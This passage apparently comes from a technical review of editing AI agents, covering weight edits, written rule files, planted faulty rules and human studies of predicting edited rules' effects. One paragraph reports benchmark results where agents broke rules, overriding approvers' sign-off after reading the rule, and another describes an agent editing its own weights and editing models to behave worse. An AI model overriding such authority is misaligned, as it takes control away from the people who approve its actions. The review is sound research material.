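The same account suggests possible side effects. The weights that extend a path spill over onto the target's square, and separate signals cancel the excess so that the path stops there. If the spill becomes 1.4 times as large and the cancelling signals stay the same, a path could run past its target. The weights also carry negative values back from obstacles to remove bad routes, so the edit might remove some routes it should keep. Comparing the solve rate on ordinary 10 by 10 boards before and after the edit would settle both questions, which one solved 40 by 40 level cannot do.

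## Language-model agents: edited weights and edited written rules

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when a program carries out the commands in its replies and adds the results to the text the model reads next. People can edit such an agent by changing its weights, as with the game-playing networks, or by changing the text it reads, which often includes rules in plain English. These rules look like the rows of an automaton's table, but no planner computes actions from them. The network processes them along with the rest of the text.

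### Rewriting one fact in the weights

Most research on weight editing concerns facts. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, use the example of a model that places a man called Watts Humphrey at the Illinois Institute of Technology. The edit should move him to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A common approach has three steps:

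1. Researchers interfere with the network's activations at one token and one layer at a time, and note where this affects the answer most. The place is often the last token of the subject's name, in a layer that processes each token separately.
2. They record the list of numbers k that reaches this layer when the model reads the question, and work out the output m that would lead the network to answer "MIT".
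3. They look for the change Δ to the layer's weights W that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖(W + Δ)k − m‖² + λ · Σ ‖Δk_j‖²

The first part is small when the edited layer produces m. The second part penalizes any change in the output for every other fact j, and λ sets how much that penalty counts. The lists k_j come from a sample of other text, such as Wikipedia.

A layer with two inputs and one output shows how the penalty works. Suppose the edited fact has inputs (1, 0) and its output should rise by 1, while a protected fact has inputs (0.6, 0.8). Adding (1, 0) to the weights produces the rise but also raises the protected fact's output by 0.6. Adding (1, −0.75) produces the same rise without changing the protected fact's output, so the formula favours it. But it also lowers the output of a third fact, outside the sample, with inputs (0, 1) by 0.75, which the first change would not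 have affected. A real layer has thousands of inputs and so more room to avoid such side effects, but the sample still covers only a small part of the model's knowledge.

### Scoring what an edit leaves alone

Researchers usually score a weight edit in three ways. Success means the edited question gets the new answer. Generalisation means rewordings of that question, such as "Who employs Watts Humphrey?", also get that answer. Locality means unrelated questions get the same answers as before, so it measures side effects.

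Locality is hard to score. One method asks the edited model unrelated questions and compares its answers with reference answers from a dataset. Liu and colleagues tried this on an unedited Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. Another model judged that its answers agreed with the references on only about 33% of 2,000 questions. On those questions, the model's top choices matched the reference wording completely in about 0.5% of cases. A more lenient score, which counts matching tokens, gave 40.6% where the model knew the answer and 37.6% where it did not, so it hardly depends on the knowledge that an edit is supposed to preserve. Part of the score comes from fluency, since "Institute of Technology" is easy to predict after "Massachusetts" whatever the question was.

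Another method is to ask the model about a colleague who also works at the Illinois institute. The edit passes if the model still gives "Illinois" a higher probability than "Massachusetts". An edit that lowered "Illinois" from 60% to 5% and raised "Massachusetts" from 1% to 2% would pass, although most of the probability would have gone to other answers.

Liu and colleagues propose directly comparing the model's probabilities before and after the edit, for example with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In this example the divergence is about 1.1 if all other answers are grouped as one, and it would be 0 if the probabilities had not changed. Their scores followed the strength of the penalty λ much more closely than the older scores did. Some earlier reports that an edit left other knowledge intact may therefore be due to an insensitive test.

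### Editing answers to moral questions

*Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applies weight editing to ethical behaviour. Each edit replaces the model's behaviour in one scenario, such as one where a student discussing a group project can either credit teammates or exaggerate their own part. The paper's definition of a good edit also requires the model's responses to all other inputs to stay exactly the same.

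The researchers tested nine models with public weights. Changing the weights reliably steered the models' answers in the edited scenario towards either better or worse behaviour. Describing the desired behaviour in the prompt instead was less reliable. They also tried such prompts on 20 commercial models, whose weights outsiders cannot change, and found that the prompts worked better for improving behaviour than for worsening it. Newer models were harder to change for the worse.

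A single edit also shifted the model's moral choices in other scenarios, across more than one type of dilemma, which is a side effect by the researchers' own definition. Scores on tests of general ability barely changed. The Llama 3 model scored 62.2% on yes-or-no knowledge questions before editing and between 61.0% and 62.0% after. On drawing conclusions from sentences, it scored 85.2% before and between 84.5% and 85.2% after. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence of low side effects, but these tests cover only knowledge and reasoning, so they would not reveal the change in moral choices. The maths score stayed above 99% throughout, so that test may have been too easy to reveal damage.

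These results come from asking models how they would behave, not from having agents carry out tasks.

### One weight change in a household agent

In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) tested an edit on complete tasks. Their agent uses Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, and works in a text-based household, where it might have to cool a mug and put it in a cabinet. It has 50 steps per task and may write up to 512 tokens in each. If it is still reasoning at that limit, it takes no action, which happened in almost half of its steps.

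The agent edited itself, with no person choosing the change. Between tasks it read the records of its own episodes, identified the overlong replies as the problem, and looked for a direction in its activations that separates concise replies from those that hit the limit. It then changed one table of weights in one attention layer, a layer that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. If x is the layer's input, the change has this form:

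W_new · x = W · x + a · (b · x)

Here a and b are fixed lists of numbers. The edit always adds a to the output, scaled by an amount that depends on the input.

The researchers then ran the edited and unedited agents on tasks not used during editing. Each task had 48 episodes, and both agents used the same random seeds.

| Measure | Unedited agent | Edited agent |
|---|---|---|
| Steps without an action | 45.9% | 39.5% |
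| Tasks completed | 41.6% | 45.2% |
| Steps per episode | 38.5 | 37.2 |
| Tokens per episode | 15,100 | 13,900 |

In 15.5% of the matched pairs of episodes, the unedited agent failed and the edited one succeeded, while in 11.9% the reverse happened. The edited agent therefore lost about three successes for every four it gained, which the averages don't show. Many of these reversals are probably due to chance, because any small change to the weights can change the course of an episode. Running the same comparison with a random edit of equal size would show how many.

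The agent could not work out the right edit directly from its own weights. It first changed the wrong place, then used the wrong sign, and chose its final version using 13 paired tests of edited and unedited copies. It kept the edit only after a further test on 256 reserved tasks. It kept no edits from three other editing sessions, including one in which an improvement on practice tests disappeared on the reserved tasks.

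### Learning a list of written rules

A person can read a written rule and change a sentence, without having to search for the right weights. A model can also write the rules. *MAC* (Thareja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns a list of rules from labelled examples, mainly for marking private information in documents. One rule it learned for court documents is to mark specific dates of personal events, such as births, but to leave vague ones such as "on a day in June".

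The weights stay fixed in the basic method. Four agents, each a language model with its own instructions, revise the list:

1. The annotator applies the present rules to eight documents, and a program collects the phrases that it missed or wrongly marked.
2. The decision agent looks at these errors and chooses whether to add, edit or remove a rule.
3. The rule proposer drafts a new rule, or the rule editor rewrites an old one.
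4. The annotator marks the same eight documents with the revised list. The change stays only if the score rises. Otherwise the agents try again, and after a few failures they keep the old list.

At intervals, the program also scores the list on 16 other documents, and the version with the highest score is the final result.

The score, F1, combines precision P (the share of marked phrases that are correct) and recall R (the share of private phrases that the model found) as 2PR / (P + R). With a model of 3 billion weights, the rules for legal documents gave a precision of 64.3% and a recall of 25.0%, so F1 was 36.0. The table gives the scores for a model with 14 billion weights. GEPA and MIPRO revise a prompt as free text instead of as a list of rules.

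| Documents | MAC | GEPA | MIPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 67.3 | 50.1 | 44.3 |
| Finance | 45.5 | 28.8 | 26.8 |
| Healthcare | 26.7 | 16.8 | 20.6 |

MAC had the highest score in eight of nine combinations of model size and document type. On a different task, in which a model turns one request into several function calls, its rules raised accuracy from 82% to 87.5%, while GEPA reached 86.0% and MIPRO reached 84.5%. The lists for documents averaged nine rules, which a person can read in a few minutes.

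The margins are uncertain because each test used only 16 documents. In a separate comparison that should have used the same setting, the 14-billion-weight model scored about 16 on healthcare documents instead of 26.7. That lower score would put it slightly below GEPA.

MAC also accepts a new rule without checking which correct answers it spoils. A rule that corrects five phrases and spoils three is kept because it raises the score. Thareja and colleagues warn that as a list of rules grows, a new rule may conflict with old ones or spoil answers that were correct before. VASO's rules were LTL formulas, so a model checker could test them for conflicts, but English sentences have no exact form to check.

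### Wrong rules planted in a playbook

To test whether a revision removes a faulty rule, researchers need to know which rules are faulty and what they do. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) therefore planted wrong rules in a playbook, a short instruction text for an agent. The agent was a model with 4 billion weights, which answered 180 questions in six categories. The three lines of its original playbook told it to think briefly, end with "Answer:", and give letters for multiple-choice questions.

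| Planted rule | Category | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round results to the nearest ten | arithmetic | 80% | 27% |
| Write counts in words | counting | 90% | 0% |
| Answer "Returns" or "Does not return" | navigation | the agent ignored the rule | the agent ignored the rule |

Overall accuracy fell from 79.4% to 53.3%. The three planted rules looked equally binding, but the agent followed only two of them. Testing across all the categories showed that the agent also applied the rule about writing counts in words to questions about coloured objects, which the rule did not mention. In a second experiment with two models, only one of ten wrong rules, the one about rounding, did enough damage to be usable. Neither model followed rules that contradicted basic facts, such as a rule that a week has six days.

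The same small model wrote the revisions. Given the current playbook and usually one failed question with its correct answer, it wrote a diagnosis and a new playbook. A rule counted as neutralised if the revised agent repaired at least half of the failures that the rule had caused. Removing a rule's text was neither necessary nor sufficient to neutralise it. The navigation rule had no effect while it was in the playbook, so deleting it repaired nothing. The rounding rule stopped doing harm when a revision limited it to cases with an explicit instruction to round, although most of its wording remained.

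When the model saw a failure from a rule's own category, its revision neutralised that rule in 44% of cases, compared with 16% for rules outside the category. The results differed greatly between the two effective rules. The model neutralised the rounding rule in five of the six cases where it saw a failure caused by that rule, but it never neutralised the rule about counts in twelve such cases. Six of those twelve diagnoses blamed the agent for not following the rule, although it had answered "five", as the rule required, when the correct answer was "5". Two revisions made the rule stricter.

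Someone who knew about the three planted lines could delete them and restore the original playbook. This would also restore the agent's behaviour, since repeated runs of an unchanged playbook gave the same results on all 180 questions. Text is easy to restore because a deleted sentence leaves no trace in the weights.

Rewriting the playbook had large side effects even without planted rules. Across 27 revisions of the original version, the average revision repaired 28% of the agent's failures but broke 31% of its correct answers, and accuracy fell by 19 points. More than half of the broken answers had the wrong form, such as no final answer before the length limit. The revisions had often dropped or changed the line that kept the reasoning short and set the answer's format, although that line was unrelated to the failure they were meant to correct. In the second experiment, the model could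 not edit that line, and revisions of the original playbook lowered accuracy by at most one point on average.

When the researcher changed only the whitespace in a playbook, the accuracy of the second model, Phi-4-mini, shifted by −1.7 to +4.2 points. A small gain after an edit to the wording could therefore have nothing to do with what the new sentence means.

### Adding a single rule to an instruction file

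Programmers give coding agents written rules in files, for example a command to run before committing a change. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evolution*, used the histories of thousands of such files to measure the effects of adding or removing a rule. For each added rule, they had a language model write a request that needed the rule without mentioning it. They gave the request to the same model with the old file and with the new one. They counted an answer as following the rule if it contained the required command, path or name.

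In one file, the new line required the agent to read a certain index of projects. Sixteen models were asked to file a note about a marketing strategy. None of their 80 answers mentioned the index with the old file, and 43 did with the new one. Across 300 such requests, average compliance rose from 25% to 66%.

| Change to the file | Effect |
|---|---|
| The full revision, including the new rule | compliance with the rule rises by 41 points |
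| Only the line with the new rule | about two thirds of the effect of the full revision |
| Unrelated text of the same length | no detectable effect |
| A rule deleted | compliance with that rule falls by 27 to 33 points |
| The full revision, for requests that do not need the rule | use of the rule's command or name rises by 2 to 6 points |
| Only explanations or examples revised | compliance with existing rules rises by about 2 points |

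Wang and colleagues' study comes closest to a proper test of a written edit, in which a person changes one rule and someone measures both compliance and unrelated behaviour. They measured both and found that the side effects were small compared with the intended change. However, they measured effects on other requests only for full revisions, which often changed several lines. Over a third of the revision commits also carry the signature of an AI agent or a bot, so people did not make all the edits. The compliance check looks for a fixed string, so it misses some answers that follow the rule in other words. Judging by human labels on a sample, the true gain is nearer 52 points.

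The effect shrinks when the agent has more to do. In a sandbox where four agents ran commands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the required action in 62% of runs with the old file and 81% with the new one, and the smallest model's rate rose from 42% to 58%. When the agents had to decide for themselves whether to open the file, about half of the gain remained. When the models gave single answers with about 40,000 tokens of other material in the context, about two fifths of the gain remained.

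Deleting a rule also has a less certain effect than deleting a transition from a plan. If the file states the same rule elsewhere, removing one copy lowers compliance by only 12 points. After maintainers replaced a rule with a different one, compliance with the old rule fell by 58 points.

### Rules that agents read and then break

An agent can also break a rule that it has read. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tested 12 models on office tasks that they could finish only by overriding someone else's authority, such as an approver's sign-off. Almost all violations happened after the rule had appeared in the agent's working text, and in most of the runs that the researchers judged, the agent had written the rule down before acting. Agents broke rules from internal documents more often than the same rules from the user. Prompting agents to keep working until the task was complete increased violations.

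The effect of an edit also depends on the kind of rule. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compares two versions of an agent that guided people through reflection exercises. Rewording rules about countable things, such as reply length, changed the agent's behaviour. Rules about manner worked partly or not at all. After a stronger instruction against praising the user, the share of turns with praise fell from 84% to 52%, although the participants were also different. An instruction to ask gently challenging questions produced them in 1.2% of turns. One instruction appeared in only one of the two prompts and made no difference.

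Other text can change how well an agent follows an unedited rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), a notice that another company had escaped an audit lowered compliance by 41 points in one model and 28 in another. A policy of putting costs first also weakened compliance, even in the models that otherwise followed the rules most closely. An edit to a paragraph about budgets can therefore weaken compliance with a safety rule elsewhere in the document.

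By contrast, *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found no detectable effect on compliance from lengthening a file from 25 to 500 lines or from adding a second file with a contradictory instruction, though both changes look risky. Compliance tended to fall as the agent wrote more code in a session. The test used a deliberately trivial rule, so results might differ for harder rules.

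Agents can also follow written text too closely. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents obeyed out-of-date descriptions of a program even when they recognised that the code contradicted them, and that adding one sentence corrected this. According to *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Xu and Wu found that one sentence raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. Adding a sentence can therefore change an agent's behaviour greatly or, as with the reflection agent, not at all.

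### Rules that do not depend on the model

A reader could use a fraction in the faulty driving table to forecast how often the car would run a red light, but a written rule contains no such number. A reader of "Always run the tests before committing" can see which behaviour the author wants, which sentence to change, and usually in which direction a change will push the agent. Measuring how often the agent obeys requires trials, and the result may not hold for another model, a longer session or a file with different text around the rule.

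A program outside the model can enforce some rules. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports that a tool called ContextCov turned written rules into automatic checks and reached 88.3% compliance, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt. In *Harness-R1*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write such a program for an agent whose weights stay fixed. Part of the program runs after the agent has chosen an action and can rewrite or block that action before it takes effect. Average success on three sets of tasks rose from 44.3% to 53.6%.

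Enforcement can still have side effects, because a block that is too broad also stops useful actions. When Shao and colleagues asked several leading models to write the code without special training, the gains were unstable, and some versions lowered the agent's score on a shopping task. But a person can read a block's condition and work out which actions it stops, as with a trap state in an automaton.

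This works only for rules that a program can check. A program can verify that the agent ran the tests before committing, but it can't as easily tell whether a question was gently challenging. The effect of editing a rule that asks for gently challenging questions therefore still depends on how the network interprets the sentence.

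## How well people foresee the effect of an edited rule

A formula or a transition table has an exact meaning, so its effect does not depend on how a network interprets a sentence. But the person editing it can still misread it. People who knew the system well have made most of the edits to automata so far. Araki and colleagues, for example, chose the edits themselves and report no user study in their papers from 2019 to 2021. The three people who edited the LEAPS programs were newcomers, but they could run each version before settling on one. Other researchers have studied how well people understand formal rules and what happens when people outside the research team change an agent's behaviour.

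### Judging whether a rule is strong enough

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can tell if a formal rule excludes bad behaviour. The rules were in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL that adds time limits and measurements, as in "always between steps 5 and 10, the height is below 2".

The 62 participants judged rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid. To win, the blue team had to reach a flag, bring it home and stay clear of the red players, who never moved. For each case, a participant saw a map and a set of conditions that the blue team's plan would meet, and chose one of three answers:

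- The conditions are valid, because every plan that meets them wins.
- They are invalid, because no plan can meet them.
- They are invalid, because some plan that meets them loses.

Suppose the conditions are "reach the flag within 20 steps" and "never enter a red player's cell". A plan to fetch the flag and walk home meets both conditions and wins, but a plan to walk to the flag and stay there also meets both and loses. The conditions are invalid because they don't guarantee a win, and anyone who checks only the first plan will wrongly judge them valid.

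Each participant judged 30 cases and got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the cases were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer, so they were usually right about valid conditions and usually wrong about conditions that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan instead of considering all the plans.

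The conditions appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so difficulty with the symbols cannot be the whole explanation.

All participants received an introduction and practice questions with feedback, so the study did not compare trained with untrained people. Participants who were already more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 people who knew the field best were very confident in both their right and wrong answers.

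Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tested a teaching method in a similar game. Some participants explored the rules by steering an agent along example routes, with or without feedback on those routes. Average accuracy was 65%, and neither group did significantly better than people who had only read the rules. The game and cases differed from those in the earlier study, so the higher average does not show that people had improved.

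Foreseeing the side effects of an edit takes the same kind of reasoning. "After this edit, the robot will never cross an obstacle" is a claim about every possible run, so one good run cannot prove it. The results apply most directly to rules like Gordon's plans, which permit many behaviours. A planner that uses a transition table takes only the best route from each starting point, but the person then has to work out which route that is.

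Siu and colleagues' results are a good reason to use a model checker, which can search all the runs. But a person still has to write the property it checks, often in LTL.

### Misreading "until"

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports how people misunderstand LTL. The project began after two of the researchers attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed it.

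The researchers first collected questions and wrong answers from 90 students in a logic course. They then tested 57 students from the next year's course, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 more students who explained their reasoning aloud. Participants translated in both directions between formulas and English, and judged whether a given run satisfied a formula.

| Task | Errors, 57 students | Errors, 29 researchers | Errors, 11 students thinking aloud |
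|---|---|---|---|
| Formula to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English to formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Editing a formula mainly means turning an intention into a formula, and participants made about twice as many errors in this direction as in the reverse. They were all students at one university and could not test formulas with a program, so error rates in practice may differ.

Many people misread "until" in LTL. The formula p U q requires q to become true at some moment, but they think q may never happen as long as p stays true. When they judged sample runs, about half of the 57 students, nine of the 11 and two of the researchers made this mistake. The count of two may be too low because each researcher saw only some of the questions.

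Everyday language encourages the mistake. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues give the example "no cookie until the homework is done" in their slides for a 2026 talk, *Eventually, Understanding*. A child who never does the homework and never eats a cookie seems to obey this rule, but violates the LTL formula ¬cookie U homework, which requires the homework to be done eventually.

The same misreading can spoil an edit. Suppose a robot has to put a sandwich in a lunchbox in a kitchen that also has a locked cabinet. As a precaution, a user adds the rule "do not open the cabinet until you have the key", written ¬open U key. The user expects this not to change the robot's behaviour, because the task does not involve the cabinet.

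| Run | With the common misreading | In LTL |
|---|---|---|
| sandwich, lunchbox, end | rule kept | rule broken |
| key, sandwich, lunchbox, end | rule kept | rule kept |
| cabinet, key, sandwich, lunchbox, end | rule broken | rule broken |

The user wanted the first run, and only that run exposes the misreading. To satisfy the formula, the planner has to send the robot for a key it doesn't need. The user could prevent this by writing (¬open U key) ∨ □¬open, which also allows the cabinet to stay closed forever.

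The mistake would be easier to see in the automaton for the combined rule. Putting the sandwich in the lunchbox without having the key would lead to a state where the agent still needs the key, not to the goal state. None of the studies here tested whether people notice such mistakes in a transition table.

Some people also think "until" means that the first condition must stop holding once the second is met. A robot that reaches the lunchbox and never lets go of the sandwich satisfies the rule "hold the sandwich until you are at the lunchbox", written hold U lunchbox, but someone who misreads "until" this way would expect the robot to release the sandwich. The mistake appeared in 15 of the 57 students' translations into English and in five from the students who thought aloud.

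When people wrote formulas, the most common mistake was to leave out "always". A formula without it applies only to the first moment of a run. Gordon's rule that every grasp must lead to a drop is □(grasp → ♦drop), where □ means "always". Without the □, a robot could wait one step, grasp something and carry it forever, and still satisfy the formula.

Experience reduces these errors but does not remove them. In a follow-up, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues studied a version of LTL for runs that end, as most robot tasks do, and again found mistakes among experts.

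### Editing a teammate's decision tree

In the next study, people could change a rule and then see the effect. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, paired a person with an agent in a version of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver as many soups as they can.

In most conditions, the agent chose its actions using a decision tree learned by reinforcement learning. The tree branched on what each cook was holding and what was in the pots and on the counters. Each path through the tree ended in a set of probabilities for actions such as "get an onion". After the researchers removed redundant branches, one of the study's two trees had only two endings and the other had three.

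The 50 participants, aged 18 to 32, formed five groups of ten. Everyone played four games in each of two kitchens.

| Group | Teammate | Between games |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | decision tree | the participant changed the tree on a screen |
| Retraining | decision tree | the agent retrained for five minutes, then the participant viewed its tree |
| Viewing | unchanged decision tree | the participant viewed the tree |
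| Hidden tree | the same unchanged tree | the participant saw no tree |
| Neural | unchanged neural policy | the participant saw no policy |

Editors could add or remove questions, change the actions and their probabilities, and expand the tree to 16 endings. They had no time limit.

The neural teammate initially outperformed the tree in tests with simulated partners, averaging 403 points to the tree's 315 in the first kitchen and 295 to 171 in the second.

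In the first kitchen, a barrier forced the cooks to pass ingredients to each other. No group improved significantly over its four games. The group with the neural teammate scored significantly higher than all four tree groups, but several editors beat the neural group's best scores in their third and fourth games. The editors' scores tended to fall after the first game before rising again.

In the second kitchen, the cooks could work separately or share ingredients to make more valuable soups. The editors scored higher than the people who only viewed the tree and improved significantly over the four games, as did the group whose agent retrained. The neural group no longer had a significant lead over the editors. People who viewed the tree without changing it did no measurably better than people who never saw it.

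No group scored close to the 408 points that two simple programmed cooks earned by sharing ingredients. Two programmed cooks that worked separately earned 306.

In the second kitchen, people who already knew decision trees improved more than others. Ratings of the system's ease of use averaged 58 but ranged from below 35 to above 75. Each group had only ten people, so a few skilled editors could have a large influence on the result.

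Editors who improved their scores may not have predicted the effects of their changes, since they could try a change, play a game and try again. The effect of an edit is also harder to predict when the agent has a human partner. Suppose a tree makes the agent serve a soup when one is ready and fetch an onion otherwise. A user who replaces "fetch an onion" with "put a tomato on the counter" knows what the agent will do when no soup is ready. But the team will score more only if the human partner uses the tomatoes and takes over fetching onions.

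### Rebuilding a driving policy with instructions

Editing a tree requires a person to understand questions, branches and probabilities. With InterPReT, a system by Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026), in *InterPReT*, people instead describe what they want in ordinary language and demonstrate it. Their test task was a car-racing game:

1. The user drives some laps with a game controller and writes instructions such as "slow down before turns".
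2. A language model turns the instructions into a small program that computes steering, acceleration and braking from named quantities, such as the car's target speed.
3. Training adjusts the numbers in the program to match the user's driving.
4. The user reads a summary of the strategy, watches the car drive from any chosen starting position, and adds or removes instructions and laps.

In one example from the paper, the car's speed is 40 and its target speed is 60. The program multiplies the difference of 20 by 0.01, so the accelerator setting is 0.2.

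Raising the target to 70 in that program would raise the setting to 0.3, as with an edit to a transition table. In InterPReT, however, training also adjusts the target speed. If a user writes "desired speed is 70" but drives slowly, training can lower the target again. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that if a user asks the car to "go fast" but drives slowly, the program treats that slow speed as fast.

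A new instruction also makes the language model rewrite the whole program from the full list of instructions, so any other part of the program could change. A user therefore cannot limit the effect of an instruction as they could when editing one table entry.

The researchers tested the system with 34 people, 29 of whom had little or no experience developing AI. Half the participants used InterPReT. The others gave only demonstrations, which trained an ordinary neural network. Everyone could train as many versions as they wanted and had to test their car at least four times before finishing.

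On the training track, the two groups' cars reached similar average speeds, 51.5 with InterPReT and 49.6 without, but the InterPReT group needed only a little over half as much demonstration data. Its cars' average speed was also about 8 points higher on ten new tracks, 8 points higher from awkward starting positions on the training track, and 11 points higher when the researchers added noise to the controls.

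The participants did not clearly foresee this pattern. Those who used InterPReT rated their cars significantly higher than the other group did on the training track, although normal runs there were about equally fast. The higher ratings may have been justified, since these participants could also test the car from awkward positions. For new tracks, where InterPReT had a clear advantage, the average ratings were 4.5 and 3.9, which was not a significant difference. Zhu and colleagues conclude that users recognised the better performance but not the features that would carry over to new tracks. But with 17 people in each group and widely varying ratings, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in expectations.

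The readable summary also seemed to help. One summary described how the car slowed at sharp corners and mentioned a variable called "border". The user then asked for maximum speed where "border" was below 0.4, and the next program contained exactly that condition. This resembles editing a threshold in a decision tree, except that a language model made the change.

### Comparing an agent before and after a change

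None of these studies asked people to read an edited rule, predict the agent's behaviour and then compare the prediction with a run. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), which comes closest to a before-and-after test, asked people to judge whether a change had improved an agent.

The 280 participants watched an agent collect coloured balls on a grid with lava. They corrected moves they disagreed with, and a program replaced the agent's policy with whichever of several ready-made policies best matched the corrections. This happened five times. The researchers warned participants that a change could make the agent worse, and showed them the old and new policies in one of these ways:

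- side by side on the board where they had given their corrections
- side by side on a random board
- side by side on a board where the two policies' scores differed most
- not at all, with only a notice that the agent had changed

The first three groups then chose which policy to keep. A choice counted as correct if that policy scored better on average over 18 different boards.

When the new policy was worse, people who had seen the board where the two policies differed most chose correctly in 72.7% of cases. People who had seen only the original board did so in 42.0%, which is worse than chance. Solomon and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to assume that feedback helps. A change can also improve the agent on the board where someone corrected it but make it worse elsewhere.

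The agents here were neural policies that participants did not edit by hand, but the result is still relevant to testing edits. Watching an edited agent only in the situation that prompted the edit gives people limited help in noticing side effects elsewhere. Finding the most informative situation required a score that reflected everything the user cared about, which users rarely have. For an agent with a planner and a small map, a program could instead compare the old and new policies and list every situation in which they choose different moves.

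People may not prefer the more useful comparison. Participants who saw the original board rated it higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent (5.06 on average, compared with 4.55 for the board with the largest difference), but they were less able to tell whether the change was an improvement.
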